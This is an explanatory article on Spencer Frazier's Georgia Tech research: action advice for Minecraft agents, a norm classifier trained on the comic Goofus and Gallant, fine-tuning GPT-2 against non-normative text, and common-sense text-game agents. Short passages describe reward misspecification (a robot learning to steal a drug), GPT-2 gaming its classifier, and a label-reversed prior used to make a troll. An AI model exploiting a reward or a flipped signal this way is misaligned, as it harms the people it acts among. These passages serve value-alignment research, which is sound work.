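# Spencer Frazier: research on teaching AI agents social norms at Georgia Tech

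## Frazier's career, Riedl's laboratory and the 2019 Minecraft study

Spencer Frazier is an artificial intelligence researcher whose publications go back to 2012, most of them from the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech) in Atlanta. In the best-known of these, Frazier and three co-authors, Md Sultan Al Nahian, Brent Harrison and Mark Riedl, trained a program on a children's comic strip to recognise acceptable behaviour, then used it to steer other AI systems. Frazier came to that subject through games. Frazier's first paper of 2019 is about using a little advice to help an agent, a program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions, get across a Minecraft map.

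### Career

Frazier's earliest papers come from the University of Southern California. In *TEAM-IT* (2012), Frazier, Newnan and colleagues studied what artificial agents could do in location-based games, which people play by moving around a real place with a mobile device. They also studied how human teams performed in the same game outdoors and in a virtual setting. A 2013 paper was about an agent that tailors fitness and health incentives to the individual player.

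Frazier moved to Georgia Tech that year. Riedl's CV, which runs to about 2017, lists him as a supervised Ph.D. student from fall 2013 to spring 2014, working on alternate reality games, which lay a fictional story over the real world. Frazier and Riedl published two papers together in 2014. One of them, *Persistent and Pervasive Real-World Sensing Using Games* (Frazier and Riedl, 2014), proposed a way for an AI system to gather data about the world by turning each data-collection task into a quest on a phone, with the players serving as its sensors.

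dblp, a computer-science bibliography, lists nothing by Frazier between 2014 and 2019, when Frazier reappears as a Georgia Tech author and begins to publish steadily. Besides the papers on social norms, it lists four from 2021 and 2022 on automatic story generation and evaluation, all co-written with Louis Castricato.

In autumn 2022 Frazier was still a Ph.D. student in Georgia Tech's School of Interactive Computing. The fullest statement of Frazier's research interests is the public notice of a thesis proposal, *Learning Social Norms from Stories* (Frazier, 2022), scheduled for 4 October that year. Frazier planned to extract norms from children's books, comics, and film and television scripts, and to use them to guide both game-playing agents and language models. Riedl was the advisor. The committee also included Harrison (by then at the University of Kentucky), Sonia Chernova (Georgia Tech),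 Ayanna Howard (Ohio State University) and Henny Admoni (Carnegie Mellon University). It is unclear from public records whether Frazier defended the thesis or what post they have held since.

Frazier may also have contributed to *COMBAT*, a March 2026 paper listed on a second bibliography page under the name Spencer Frazier. The researchers trained a model on recordings of the fighting game Tekken 3 and supplied it only with the first player's actions. It learned to generate plausible counter-attacks for the second player. The paper's focus on games makes it likely that this is the same Spencer Frazier.

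### Riedl's laboratory

Riedl completed a doctorate in 2004 with a thesis on story generation and has taught at Georgia Tech since 2007. Georgia Tech lists Riedl as director of the Entertainment Intelligence Lab and describes the research field as the overlap of artificial intelligence, virtual worlds and storytelling. But Frazier and Riedl (2019) gave their affiliation as the Human-Centered AI Lab in their Minecraft paper, *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning in Minecraft with Action Advice*. A Georgia Tech podcast announcement, *Generating Buzz* (2025), introduces Riedl as director of the "Entertainment Intelligence and Human-Centered AI Labs".

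The second name fits how the work has broadened. Riedl's profile on the laboratory's site, *Mark Riedl*, still lists story understanding and generation first among his recent interests, but the list ends with "teaching virtual agents to behave safely". Stories link the two interests, and explaining why requires a few terms.

### Value alignment, reward and learning from stories

In the thesis proposal, Frazier defines value alignment as the property of an agent that can pursue only those goals and activities that benefit humans. *Learning norms from stories*, the 2020 paper on the comic-strip classifier, gives the same definition. The word "only" makes the definition demanding, since an agent that does its job well but occasionally harms a bystander does not meet it.

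The agents learn by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. After each action the environment returns a number, the reward, and the agent adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as it can over time. Training produces a policy, a rule that picks an action in every situation. The designer writes the rule for the reward, and if that rule leaves something out, the agent can learn behaviour the designer didn't want. Suppose a robot has to fetch a prescription drug, and it gains reward for bringing the drug home and loses a little for every action along the way. Snatching the drug and walking out takes fewer actions than waiting in the queue, so a robot that learns well will steal the drug.

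Riedl and Harrison, then a postdoctoral fellow in Riedl's group, used a pharmacy example of this kind in a 2016 workshop paper, *Using stories to teach human values to artificial agents*. Their remedy built on Scheherazade, an existing system from the laboratory that collects many short stories from online workers about one common situation, such as going to a restaurant, and merges them into a model of what usually happens and in what order. Riedl and Harrison used such a model to reward the agent when its next action matches a step that the stories allow at that stage. The agent therefore does best by acting like the people in the stories, who queue and pay.

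The weakness is that somebody has to commission stories for each situation. Other approaches to value alignment have a similar problem, because they infer human values by watching what people do or asking which outcomes they prefer. Such data, as Frazier points out, is expensive to acquire, whereas plenty of stories already exist. That argument leads to the comic strip, but in 2019 Frazier first tried a more direct way of getting human judgement into a learning agent, by having a teacher tell it what to do.

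### The problem of places that look alike

The Minecraft study examines how much a teacher can speed up an agent's training without talking all the time. It does not address norms, and the agent's goal is harmless and fixed in advance. But as in the later work on norm-following agents, a second source of judgement, outside the reward, biases the agent's choice of action.

Frazier and Riedl focused on perceptual aliasing, the problem that arises when different places look nearly the same. Minecraft builds its world from blocks with repeating textures, so an agent close to a wall sees much the same image at any point along any wall, and a tall wall also hides distant landmarks it could navigate by. A corridor between two hedges looks the same halfway along as it does near the end. An agent that learns from pixels therefore gets conflicting feedback about what appears to be a single scene, because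 the right action is to turn in one place and to walk on in another.

Many researchers avoid the problem by giving walls different colours or adding markers. Frazier and Riedl considered this artificial, since the real world often has high aliasing, so they designed a difficult map. It measured 20 by 20 blocks, with high walls around the border and a hedge corridor across the middle. One half mirrored the other, and the central area looked identical from each compass direction. The only easily recognised features were three coloured buildings and a stationary character on the far side. The agent had to reach that character, as a player does in a role-playing game to deliver an item or pick up a quest.

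The agent had four actions: walk forward, turn left, turn right and turn around. Each action deducted half a point. Reaching the character earned 15,000 points, and reaching the corridor's entrance and its exit along the way earned 1,500 each. A run ended on arrival or after 1,000 actions, so an agent that got nowhere scored −500 and one that succeeded scored close to 18,000. The score therefore shows clearly whether an agent arrived but barely reflects how direct its route was, since a route of 50 actions scores only 375 points more than one of 800, about 2% of the total.

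### Two ways of taking advice

All the agents in the study shared one learning method, a deep Q-network. The idea behind it is to estimate a value Q(s, a) for taking action a in situation s, meaning the total reward the agent can expect from there on. After each action the agent corrects its estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. The bracket is the difference between the old estimate and what the agent has now learned, and α sets how much of that difference to correct. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In a small world, a table can hold these values. Minecraft has too many possible views for that, so a neural network estimates the values from the 50 most recent frames in greyscale. Frazier and Riedl set γ at 0.95,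 so 15,000 points lying 100 actions ahead count for only about 89 now. The goal therefore has little effect on the estimates for an agent still near the start, which is why the two rewards along the way matter.

The first way of adding a teacher was Feedback Arbitration, a method that Riedl, Harrison and others had published in 2017. The teacher's suggestions go into a queue and expire after a while. At each step the agent may try a random action, as learners of this kind ordinarily do. Otherwise it checks its confidence by comparing the network's current prediction error with the largest error recorded so far. It follows its own policy when confidence is high and takes the teacher's advice when confidence is low. The original method also tracked how consistent the teacher was, but Frazier and Riedl left that part out to concentrate on aliasing, so their agents could not detect an unreliable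 teacher.

Newtonian Action Advice, which the researcher Samantha Krening introduced in 2018, uses the same confidence check in this study but also has the agent keep following advice for several steps. A setting called friction determines how many. The name refers to Newton's law that a moving body keeps moving. Krening's version stored its values in a table and worked in flat grid worlds, so Frazier and Riedl had to rebuild it around a neural network. They also had to change the form of the advice, because it makes sense to keep walking for several steps but not to keep turning. Their teacher named a compass direction, and the agent turned that way and walked forward for the set number of steps. They chose a cautious friction setting of two.

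This adaptation slightly confounds the comparison. The single word "north" can now produce a turn and two steps forward, which would take several suggestions with an agent that takes one action at a time. Some of the Newtonian agent's advantage could therefore come from the richer vocabulary rather than from persistence. The study did not include a run with compass directions and a friction of one, which would have separated the two effects.

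### The experiment and its results

The teacher was a program that had complete information about the map. It always gave the best advice unless Frazier and Riedl set it to give random advice part of the time. They varied how often it advised (5% or 1% of the time) and how accurate it was (100% or 50%), and tested all four combinations. A third agent, the baseline, used the same network but ignored all advice. Every agent trained for at least 250 runs under each condition, and the researchers repeated this in at least five sessions per method. The baseline had so much trouble settling on a policy that they let its runs last 1,500 actions, compared with 1,000 for the other agents.

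Both advised agents still converged on a good policy much faster than the baseline, and the Newtonian agent was the fastest. Accurate advice helped more than inaccurate advice, and frequent advice helped more than rare advice. The Newtonian agent's lead over Feedback Arbitration was clear when advice was both frequent and accurate. More surprisingly, Frazier and Riedl concluded that even the 50% teacher was better than none.

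Maps of where each agent spent its time help explain the ranking. The baseline lingered near the start and in the first half of the hedge corridor, and it tended to follow the hedges, where views are hardest to tell apart. The Feedback Arbitration agent behaved similarly, although it eventually learned the task. The Newtonian agent moved through the corridor much more evenly and spent far less time at the hedges, which left more of its training for the area around the goal.

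Frazier and Riedl argue that the advice works as a memory aid. To cross a stretch where everything looks alike, an agent has to learn to keep going even when its view stays the same for a while. Advice that persists for a few steps keeps it moving until its own policy can do so. Across all conditions, the Feedback Arbitration agent used an average of 42 pieces of advice per run, compared with 57 for the Newtonian agent. Frazier and Riedl guess that it consulted its teacher less because it became confident while following the edges of the maze, rather than because it needed less help. That is plausible, and it points to a general weakness of asking for help only when unsure, since an agent can be confident in a bad habit.

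Policies learned in games often work only on the map they were learned on, so Frazier and Riedl also took a Newtonian agent that had trained for 250 runs, rotated the map by 90 degrees and continued training. The agent converged again in fewer than 40 runs, and they concluded that the visual features in its network were general enough to transfer. The test was mild because the rotated map had the same hedges, buildings and textures and the agent was still learning as it adapted, but it does show that the agent had not simply memorised a sequence of turns.

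### What a simulated teacher leaves out

Frazier and Riedl had good reasons to use a program instead of a person, since they needed a great many runs and no person could be relied on to be wrong exactly half the time. As a result, the study provides no evidence about people. Its rates of 5% and 1% represent an attentive teacher and a tired one, but no one measured how tiring either rate would be for a person.

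The errors are a bigger worry, because a person's mistakes are more likely to repeat than the program's. The program's mistakes were random, so good advice could outweigh them over a long training run. A person who watches from the agent's viewpoint may get lost in the same corridor as the agent and give the same wrong instruction each time. The finding that poor advice beats no advice may not hold with such a teacher, particularly with the check on the teacher's consistency removed. But a person can also see when a learner is stuck and save their advice for that moment, which might make advice given 1% of the time much more useful than it was in this study.

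Earlier evidence from human teachers all came from simpler worlds. In 2018, Krening and Karen Feigh, a Georgia Tech engineer, found that people rated a Newtonian agent as more intelligent and less frustrating to train than a standard learner. Feigh then joined Frazier and Riedl for a 2021 study of the teacher's experience. In *Effect of Interaction Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents on Human Satisfaction*, Srivastava, Frazier and colleagues compared four ways of interacting with an agent that sees only part of its world. In more complex settings, the agent collected less reward and needed more advice. Teachers' satisfaction depended mostly on whether the agent complied with their advice, how quickly and reliably it responded, and how much instruction it needed. Compliance is a problem for both of the 2019 methods, because each lets the agent disregard its teacher whenever its own confidence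 is high.

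## Learning social norms from a children's comic strip, 2019 to 2020

Teaching an agent which ways of reaching a goal other people would accept is harder than guiding it through a maze, because the teacher would have to foresee every situation in which the agent might go wrong. In *Learning norms from stories*, Frazier, Al Nahian, Riedl and Harrison proposed taking knowledge of what people accept from existing stories. Frazier and Al Nahian contributed equally. The version posted online in December 2019 lists Frazier first and the conference version of February 2020 lists Al Nahian first, so later papers cite the same work under both names.

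### Why a prior, and why stories

The four researchers saw three problems with letting a machine learn values by imitating people. First, what an agent learns from a demonstration often doesn't apply to situations the demonstrator never faced. Second, demonstrations take a lot of people's time, and an agent that learns on the job may do harm before it has seen enough of them. Third, it is hard to demonstrate *not* doing something. When someone walks past an unlocked bicycle without taking it, the agent sees only a person walking down a street. Written rules don't solve the problem either, because there are endlessly many bad outcomes to cover and an agent can obey a rule to the letter while defeating its purpose.

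Their alternative was a prior, which in statistics means what one believes before seeing the evidence. Here it is a model of acceptable behaviour, trained beforehand, that biases another system toward such behaviour from the start. The term is "value-aligned prior" in the 2020 paper and "normative prior" in later ones. The researchers thought it might sometimes replace imitation, but would more likely make imitation easier.

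Stories are a good source for such a prior because they include the bad conduct that demonstrations leave out. Their heroes tend to display the virtues a society admires, and their villains break its norms. Using existing stories also avoids the need to commission new ones, as Riedl and Harrison's 2016 system required.

### Normative does not mean moral

The researchers call behaviour normative if it conforms to what a society expects and non-normative if it doesn't. Neither term is a moral judgement. Peng, Li and colleagues, including Frazier, state in *Reducing Non-Normative Text Generation from Language Models* (2020) that non-normative behaviour need not be immoral and only has to fall short of standards that other members of the group share. For example, someone who sings loudly on a bus breaks a norm but may not wrong anyone.

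The machine ethics survey *Assessing Moral Judgment by Large Language Models*, by Clausen, Kutuzov and colleagues, covers 45 datasets for testing moral judgement. It deliberately leaves out social etiquette because being polite is not the same as being morally right.

Frazier's group later described its approach as descriptive ethics, which records what people accept without judging whether they should. In *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (2021), Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues call the goal "normative alignment" and present it as a subset of value alignment. But it is not strictly a subset, because a society can expect conduct that harms some of its members, and an agent that followed every norm of such a society would not be value-aligned.

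### A comic strip that labels itself

Stories seldom spell out the norms they depend on, because writers assume that readers know them. Children's stories are an exception. The comic strip *Goofus and Gallant*, which the American children's magazine *Highlights* has printed since the 1940s, shows two boys in everyday situations. Gallant always behaves properly and Goofus always behaves badly. This made the strip unusually convenient as training data, because the researchers could label each sentence by which boy was acting and didn't have to pay anyone to do it.

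The researchers used only strips from 1995 to 2017 because manners have changed a great deal since the 1940s. They took the text from each panel, ignored the pictures, and replaced the boys' names with pronouns so that a classifier couldn't score perfectly just by learning the two names. This left 1,387 sentences, along the lines of "He finished his chores before playing." They used half for training and half for testing.

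The researchers compared four kinds of classifier. One was a network that reads a sentence in both directions, and another was designed to tell positive from negative sentiment. The other two, BERT and XLNet, were language models already trained on large amounts of English text. The researchers fine-tuned, or trained further, these two on the comic's sentences. Later papers call the resulting classifier the GG model.

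### Results on the comic

BERT did best, labelling 90.8% of the unseen sentences correctly. XLNet reached 84.6%, the sentiment network 75.4% and the two-way reader 68.7%. BERT's accuracy fell to 61.4% when it had only its general training in English and none on the comic.

Twenty people who labelled sentences from the strip agreed with its labels 81.8% of the time. BERT had seen almost 700 labelled examples and could learn what this strip presents as acceptable, while the participants had to rely on their own sense of what is acceptable. Its higher score therefore does not mean that it knew more about manners than they did. When the participants called a sentence normative, they were right 92.5% of the time (their precision), but they recognised only 76.8% of the sentences that the strip presents as normative (their recall).

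A classifier could also do well on such material by picking up on pleasant and unpleasant words. *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment* (Al Nahian, Tasrin et al., 2025), a later paper that Frazier co-authored, tested this with an off-the-shelf sentiment model. That model labelled only 62.5% of the sentences correctly, against 94.1% for a BERT model trained on 832 sentences from the strip, so sentiment alone does not explain the BERT model's accuracy.

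Another result in the same paper is harder to reconcile with the high scores. Al Nahian and colleagues also trained classifiers on a subset of 819 panels, all from 2001 to 2017, for which they had kept the pictures. On this subset BERT scored about 73% from the text, and adding the pictures raised the best score to 76.8%. The smaller training set probably isn't the reason, since it had 655 sentences, only slightly fewer than the set behind the original 90.8%. Older strips may be easier to classify, but this could explain at most part of the gap, because even a classifier that labelled every older sentence correctly would have needed about 90% on the newer ones to reach 94.1% overall. The 90.8% may therefore be weaker evidence of how well BERT handles new sentences than it seems.

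### Two unfamiliar kinds of story

A prior is only useful if it works on material it was not trained on, so the researchers tested the trained classifier on a new kind of text with no further training, a method called zero-shot transfer.

The first test set came from *Plotto*, a 1928 handbook of plot points for fiction writers. The researchers removed the openly racist and misogynistic ones, leaving 900 of the original 1,462. For the second set, they picked 800 events by hand from fan-written summaries of science fiction such as *Star Trek*, *Babylon 5* and *Star Wars*. They split sentences that mixed good and bad conduct.

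Five online workers labelled each item. For *Plotto*, the researchers asked them to consider whether the behaviour would be surprising in its context. For science fiction, they asked them to judge by the standards of the fictional universe, so ordinary life aboard a starship would not count as deviant. Surprise is an imperfect substitute for disapproval, though. Giving a stranger a large sum of money is surprising, but few people would object to it.

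The researchers then discarded items without enough agreement among the workers. They kept a *Plotto* item if at most one of the five workers dissented, which left 555 of the 900. They kept a science fiction event only if the vote was unanimous, which left 445 of the 800. This made the labels reliable, but it also made the test easier than real use would be, because an agent will also meet cases like the roughly two in five items that were discarded. The stricter rule probably made the science fiction set more clear-cut than the *Plotto* set.

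### What the accuracy figures hide

The best zero-shot accuracy was 74.1% on *Plotto*, from BERT, and 73.1% on science fiction, from XLNet. Both sound like respectable drops from 90.8%. But accuracy means little without knowing how common each class is, and the paper does not list that for the test sets. It can be worked out from the other figures. If A is accuracy, P precision and R recall, the share of items in the positive class is

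share = (1 − A) / (1 + R/P − 2R)

On *Plotto*, BERT had an accuracy of 0.741, a precision of 0.494 and a recall of 0.535. These published figures fit exactly if 71 of the 278 plot points in the test half, or 25.5%, were positive. Positive presumably means normative, as it does for the comic, and it makes sense for normative items to be in the minority in a handbook of dramatic conflicts. On that count, BERT found 38 of the 71 normative plot points and wrongly marked another 39 as normative. It labelled 206 of the 278 correctly, while a program that labelled everything non-normative would have got 207 right, or 74.5%.

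By accuracy alone, then, BERT did no better on *Plotto* than a program that ignores the text. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is a better guide because it takes account of both kinds of correct answer and both kinds of error:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP and TN are the numbers of positive and negative items that the classifier labels correctly. FP is the number of negative items it labels positive, and FN is the number of positive items it labels negative. A perfect classifier scores 1. One that guesses at random scores about 0, and one that always gives the same answer is scored 0 by convention. BERT's counts of 38, 168, 39 and 33 give 0.338, the figure in the paper. Some of what BERT learned from the comic did transfer, but its answers correlated fairly weakly with the workers' labels.

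On science fiction, 140 of the 223 test items were positive, so always answering "positive" would be about 63% accurate. XLNet got 163 right, which is ten percentage points better, and its MCC was 0.427. The researchers concluded from the accuracy figures that transfer worked less well here than on *Plotto*, but both language models had a higher MCC on science fiction.

| Classifier | Comic | *Plotto* | Science fiction |
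|---|---|---|---|
| Always the commoner class | about 51% (0) | 74.5% (0) | 62.8% (0) |
| BERT, trained on the comic | 90.8% (0.818) | 74.1% (0.338) | 65.0% (0.381) |
| XLNet, trained on the comic | 84.6% (0.702) | 54.3% (0.307) | 73.1% (0.427) |
| BERT, fine-tuned on the new material | – | 83.8% (0.544) | 87.4% (0.747) |
| XLNet, fine-tuned on the new material | – | 83.8% (0.552) | 83.9% (0.658) |

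*Accuracy, with MCC in brackets. The first row is calculated from the published figures.*

Different classifiers achieved the best zero-shot scores on science fiction and *Plotto*. XLNet, which scored highest on science fiction, fell to 54.3% on *Plotto* because it classified about two thirds of the plot points as normative. A prior is meant for new kinds of stories that have no labels, but someone with such stories would not know which of the two classifiers to choose.

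Fine-tuning on half of each new set greatly improved the results, to 83.8% for both language models on *Plotto* and 87.4% for BERT on science fiction. It is unclear how much the comic contributed, because the researchers did not report training BERT on the new labels alone. On *Plotto*, the fine-tuned BERT still missed 32 of the 71 normative plot points.

The group's 2021 paper on norm-following agents, by Al Nahian and colleagues, gives the classifier's zero-shot scores as 83% and 85%, but the conference paper gives them as 74.1% and 73.1%. The 83% resembles a score after fine-tuning. None of the original transfer tests gave an accuracy of 85%, although XLNet's 84.6% on the comic itself rounds to it. Readers who know the classifier only from the 2021 paper will think it transfers much better than it did. Peng and colleagues had already found that it transferred poorly to everyday short stories.

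### Whose norms?

The researchers themselves raised the objection that somebody has to decide whose values such a model reflects. They answered that this one reflects Western, specifically American, norms, and that anyone with labelled stories from another society could retrain it. The method does allow this, but few publishers have spent decades printing matched examples of good and bad behaviour, and the researchers acknowledged in the 2021 paper that such collections are "not particularly common".

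The datasets usually used in place of the comic are also biased. Clausen and colleagues found that most of the datasets they surveyed trace back to three, which were built mainly from Reddit posts and the judgements of crowd workers. They note that Reddit's users are disproportionately young North American men. The comic is no more representative, but its norms are known to come from the editors of one children's magazine.

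Large language models have since made a special corpus much less necessary for learning American norms. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025), Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues had models estimate how appropriate Americans would find 555 combinations of behaviour and place, such as reading in church or laughing at a job interview. GPT-4.5's estimates were closer to the average American rating than any of the 555 participants' ratings were, and three newer models each beat at least 96% of the participants. The comparison somewhat favours the models, because they had to predict the average while participants gave their own opinions.

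Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, compared four models with survey ratings of 150 everyday scenarios in 90 societies. The models estimated the differences between societies at about half their real size or less. Their estimates of which societies were stricter about a given behaviour were also poor, with an average correlation of 0.23 to 0.33. Asking in the local language helped a little. When Eriksson and colleagues named no society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to the ones they gave for the United States. So the 2020 answer still holds, in that a model of another society's norms needs good data from that society. But a builder who uses a current language model without specifying a society is likely to get American norms.

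### Reversed labels

A second objection is that the same data can train a harmful model. If someone swaps the labels, the classifier will favour whatever Goofus does. The researchers warned that someone could use such a classifier to turn a language model into a troll or to push a robot toward harmful actions. According to the 2021 paper, flipping the sign of the finished classifier's output would be enough, without any retraining.

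The researchers replied that the prior is mainly meant to complement demonstrations, so further demonstrations of good behaviour could correct an agent that started from a reversed prior. This would help if somebody reversed the labels by accident, but it does little against someone who does it on purpose, because that person also controls the rest of the training and has no reason to add the demonstrations. Still, the risk isn't unique to this classifier, since any signal that can reward good behaviour can reward bad behaviour when reversed.

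### Sentences without context

The third limitation applies even when everyone means well. The classifier judges one sentence at a time, but whether an act is acceptable often depends on what came before. For example, taking a bag off a train is fine if it is your own, but the sentence "He picked up the bag and left" doesn't show whose bag it is. The researchers recognised that this matters especially for reinforcement learning agents, which act in long sequences.

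Even a single panel can contain two acts that need different labels. The 2025 paper gives the example of a boy who tells his father he thinks he broke the camera, and apologises. Breaking the camera was bad and owning up was good, but the classifier can assign only one label to both.

In *Machine Learning Approaches for Principle Prediction in Naturally Occurring Stories* (2022), Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues tried to make the labels more specific. Crowd workers described in their own words the social principle that each panel upholds or violates. The researchers grouped the answers into 13 principles, such as patience, cleanliness and respect, which gave them 772 labelled panels. Knowing the principle would help people see why a classifier had flagged something and correct it when it was wrong.

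The better of their two models picked the right principle for 32% of the test panels, while people did so for 14%. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the model was tested on 155 panels and the people on 13, one for each principle. The low human score mainly suggests that the principles overlap. A boy who helps to clear the table is being cooperative, helpful and polite, but the scoring accepted only one answer.

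In the 2025 paper, Al Nahian and colleagues replaced these labels with principles that GPT-4o chose from a list of 27, and people checked a sample. They also tested whether a written description of the scene would help a classifier name the main principle. Accuracy was practically the same with the description (52.3%) as without it (52.9%). They suspect that the long descriptions distracted the classifier. It's also possible that the classifier needed context from before the panel, which a description of the picture can't supply.

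## Steering language models and adding common sense to game agents, 2020

In January 2020, a month after the comic-strip paper went online, Peng and colleagues described how to use a sentence classifier to change what a language model writes. Frazier was the third of four authors. Later that year, Frazier and Sahith Dambekodi contributed equally to a workshop paper in which the researchers gave an agent in a text game some everyday knowledge, such as what a bathroom usually contains.

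### Penalising GPT-2

The language model was GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. It writes by repeatedly predicting the next word, which it learned to do from text collected across the internet. That text contains plenty of cruelty and rule-breaking, so GPT-2 produces some too. Peng and colleagues wanted to change the model itself, so they fine-tuned it using the classifier's labels as a training signal. Using the classifier only to discard bad sentences would not have stopped the model from writing them.

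The training repeats three steps. GPT-2 receives a sentence and writes a continuation. The classifier labels the continuation normative or non-normative. If the label is non-normative, the training program adds a penalty to the model's loss, the number that training tries to reduce. For a single word, the loss measures how unlikely the model considered that word. A loss of 3 means that it gave the word a probability of about 5%. The penalty for a sentence s is

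u(s) = ρβ(1 − C(s)) × mean word loss, where β = 1 − 0.05i

C(s) is the classifier's label, 1 for normative and 0 for non-normative, so a normative sentence receives no penalty. The constant ρ sets the overall strength, and i is the training iteration number.

Suppose GPT-2 writes a non-normative sentence with a mean word loss of 3, and ρ is 1. At iteration 1, β is 0.95 and the penalty is 2.85, which nearly doubles the loss. At iteration 10, β is 0.5 and the penalty is 1.5. By iteration 20, the penalty would be zero. The steering therefore fades during training, presumably so that training the model to avoid bad behaviour doesn't make its writing worse.

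The formula doesn't account for how serious the offence is. With a yes-or-no label, pushing into a queue gets the same penalty as a stabbing if the wording is equally predictable. An unusual sentence has a higher word loss than a predictable one, so it gets a larger penalty. This is slightly odd, because GPT-2 is more likely to write the predictable sentence again.

### Why people had to rate the output

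The same classifier is used both to train GPT-2 and to evaluate the results. Peng and colleagues found that it agreed with people on 81% to 90% of generated sentences, depending on the material. A sentence that the classifier wrongly accepts incurs no penalty. If the classifier tended to approve of any sentence containing the word "helped", for example, GPT-2 could learn to write "He helped himself to the cash in the till." The classifier's scores would then show a large improvement even though the stories were no better.

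Only a judge not involved in the training can rule this out, so Peng and colleagues also asked people to rate the output. These ratings show a real improvement on three kinds of story.

| Kind of story | Test size | Non-normative before | Non-normative after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday stories | 50 | 58% | 23% |
| *Plotto* | 50 | 73% | 53% |
| Science fiction | 300 | 27% | 18% |

The paper's abstract gives the reduction as 27% to 61%, which are relative figures. On *Plotto*, the handbook of plot points, the share fell by 20 percentage points, which is 27% of the original 73%.

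Two of the tests are small enough for chance to matter. If the before and after figures come from separate random samples of the sizes shown, the 95% margin of error on the fall is about 18 points for everyday stories, 19 for *Plotto* and 7 for science fiction. The 35-point fall on everyday stories is well outside its margin, but the 20-point fall on *Plotto* barely exceeds its own, so the true improvement there could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly 40 points.

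More than half of the *Plotto* continuations were still non-normative after training. This is unsurprising because about three quarters of the handbook's own labelled plot points are non-normative, and a continuation tends to follow what came before it. A lower figure may not always be better, since stories need characters who behave badly. A novelist might want a model that can write a convincing thief, whereas a company running a customer-service chatbot would not. The method does not distinguish between these uses, because it penalises a sentence that describes bad behaviour whether or not the story presents that behaviour as acceptable.

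### The comic's limits, and sentiment as a substitute

The everyday stories came from ROCStories, a collection of very short stories about ordinary life. The classifier trained on *Goofus and Gallant* did not transfer well to these stories, even though they seem the most similar to the comic, so Peng and colleagues replaced it for that part of the study. The largest improvement in the table is therefore evidence that the fine-tuning method works with a suitable classifier, but not that training on a comic strip can produce one.

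A possible reason for the poor transfer is that every panel of the comic is about manners, while most sentences in an everyday story are not. "She bought a new lamp" neither follows nor breaks a norm in any interesting sense, and a classifier trained on the comic would not learn how to label it.

Sentiment classifiers were already widely available in 2020, so penalising GPT-2 for negative sentences would have been much easier. Peng and colleagues found that sentiment could not substitute for normativity. The two labels disagreed on 47% of the sentences, when labels assigned by coin toss would disagree on about half.

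Sentiment does not always match normativity. A model steered by sentiment would learn to avoid sentences like "He wept at his grandmother's funeral," which is sad but entirely normative, and to keep sentences like "They laughed all the way home with the stolen bikes," which is cheerful but not normative.

### Feedback training since 2020

Training a language model on a second model's judgements has since become routine, though Peng and colleagues did not start the practice. *CAMEL* (2026), a paper on models that score text, dates the practice to 2017 and its adaptation to language to about 2019. The usual form is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes as common and "well-established".

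People compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. As the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, a second language model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices and then supplies the reward during training. Developers can collect new comparisons as the first model changes and use them to update the reward model. Because the reward model learns from the kind of text it scores, this avoids much of the problem that Peng and colleagues had with ROCStories, where their classifier learned from one kind of text and was applied to another.

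AI systems now also do some of the judging, in some cases by checking answers against written principles. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Sonnet 5 describes training aimed at the values in a written constitution, and also mentions paid workers who choose between outputs. But scorers are still sometimes wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* points out that human feedback can be inconsistent, incomplete or systematically mistaken. A reward model trained on such feedback will learn the same mistakes.

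### A game about getting ready for work

GPT-2 learned a good deal of everyday knowledge from its training text, but an agent that learns only by trial and error has to discover everything itself, including facts that no person would need to be told. In *Playing Text-Based Games with Common Sense*, Dambekodi, Frazier and colleagues (2020) tried to give agents some of this everyday knowledge from an outside source.

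In a text-based game, the player reads a description of a place and types a command such as "open door". The player sees only one location at a time but can type an enormous number of possible commands, about 1.64 × 10¹⁴ at every step in the well-known game *Zork*. An agent can't try them all, so it needs some idea of which commands are sensible.

The researchers chose *9:05*, a game in which the player has to take a shower, put on clean clothes, drive to work and deal with a few things there. People find this trivial, but it was among the hardest games for agents. Only a few sequences of 25 to 30 specific actions reach the end, and the game gives its only point for getting there. An agent that starts by typing commands more or less at random will almost never earn that point, so it has nothing to learn from.

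Dambekodi and colleagues therefore added rewards along the way. The agent earned one point each for entering the bedroom, entering the bathroom, taking off its watch, taking off its dirty clothes, dropping them and entering the shower. It could collect each reward only once and only in that order, so it could not earn points by walking in and out of the bathroom. A score of 2 means the agent reached the bathroom, and a score of 6 means it got into the shower.

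### Inferring objects or re-ranking commands

All the agents in the study kept a knowledge graph, a growing list of three-part facts such as "bathroom – has – sink". The basic agent, KG-A2C, extracted these facts from the game's descriptions and used them to choose its next command. It discarded any command that mentioned an object not in the graph.

One way to add common sense was to put more facts into the graph, which the researchers did with two different models. For one agent, they used COMET, a model trained on a large database of everyday facts, to take what the agent had read about a place and add things such a place usually has. The other agent, Q\*BERT, generated questions about its surroundings, including which objects were present and what attributes a thing had. A language model answered the questions, and the agent stored the answers as facts.

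The other way was to keep the graph as it was and change how the agent chose among its commands. This agent took the most promising commands from its own network and used BERT, the language model that had also done best on the comic strip, to rate how naturally each one followed from the commands before it. It then re-ranked them and chose again. After "take off clothes", for example, "enter shower" should rate higher than "open wallet". This is a form of policy shaping, which re-weights an agent's choices and which the group later used for norms.

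### Deleting the shower

In the first experiment, the agents played with the full descriptions. The basic agent got stuck in the bathroom. The re-ranking agent sometimes got as far as dropping its clothes, for a score of 5, but its average score was similar to the basic agent's. Both agents that inferred extra facts reliably got through the shower and reached the part of the game where the player drives to work. Those two agents did not differ significantly.

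This result leaves some doubt about whether common sense was responsible. Q\*BERT's language model may have extracted information from the descriptions better than the basic agent's rules did, and COMET may have filled in objects that those rules had missed. Either would help even if the text already contained everything the agent needed.

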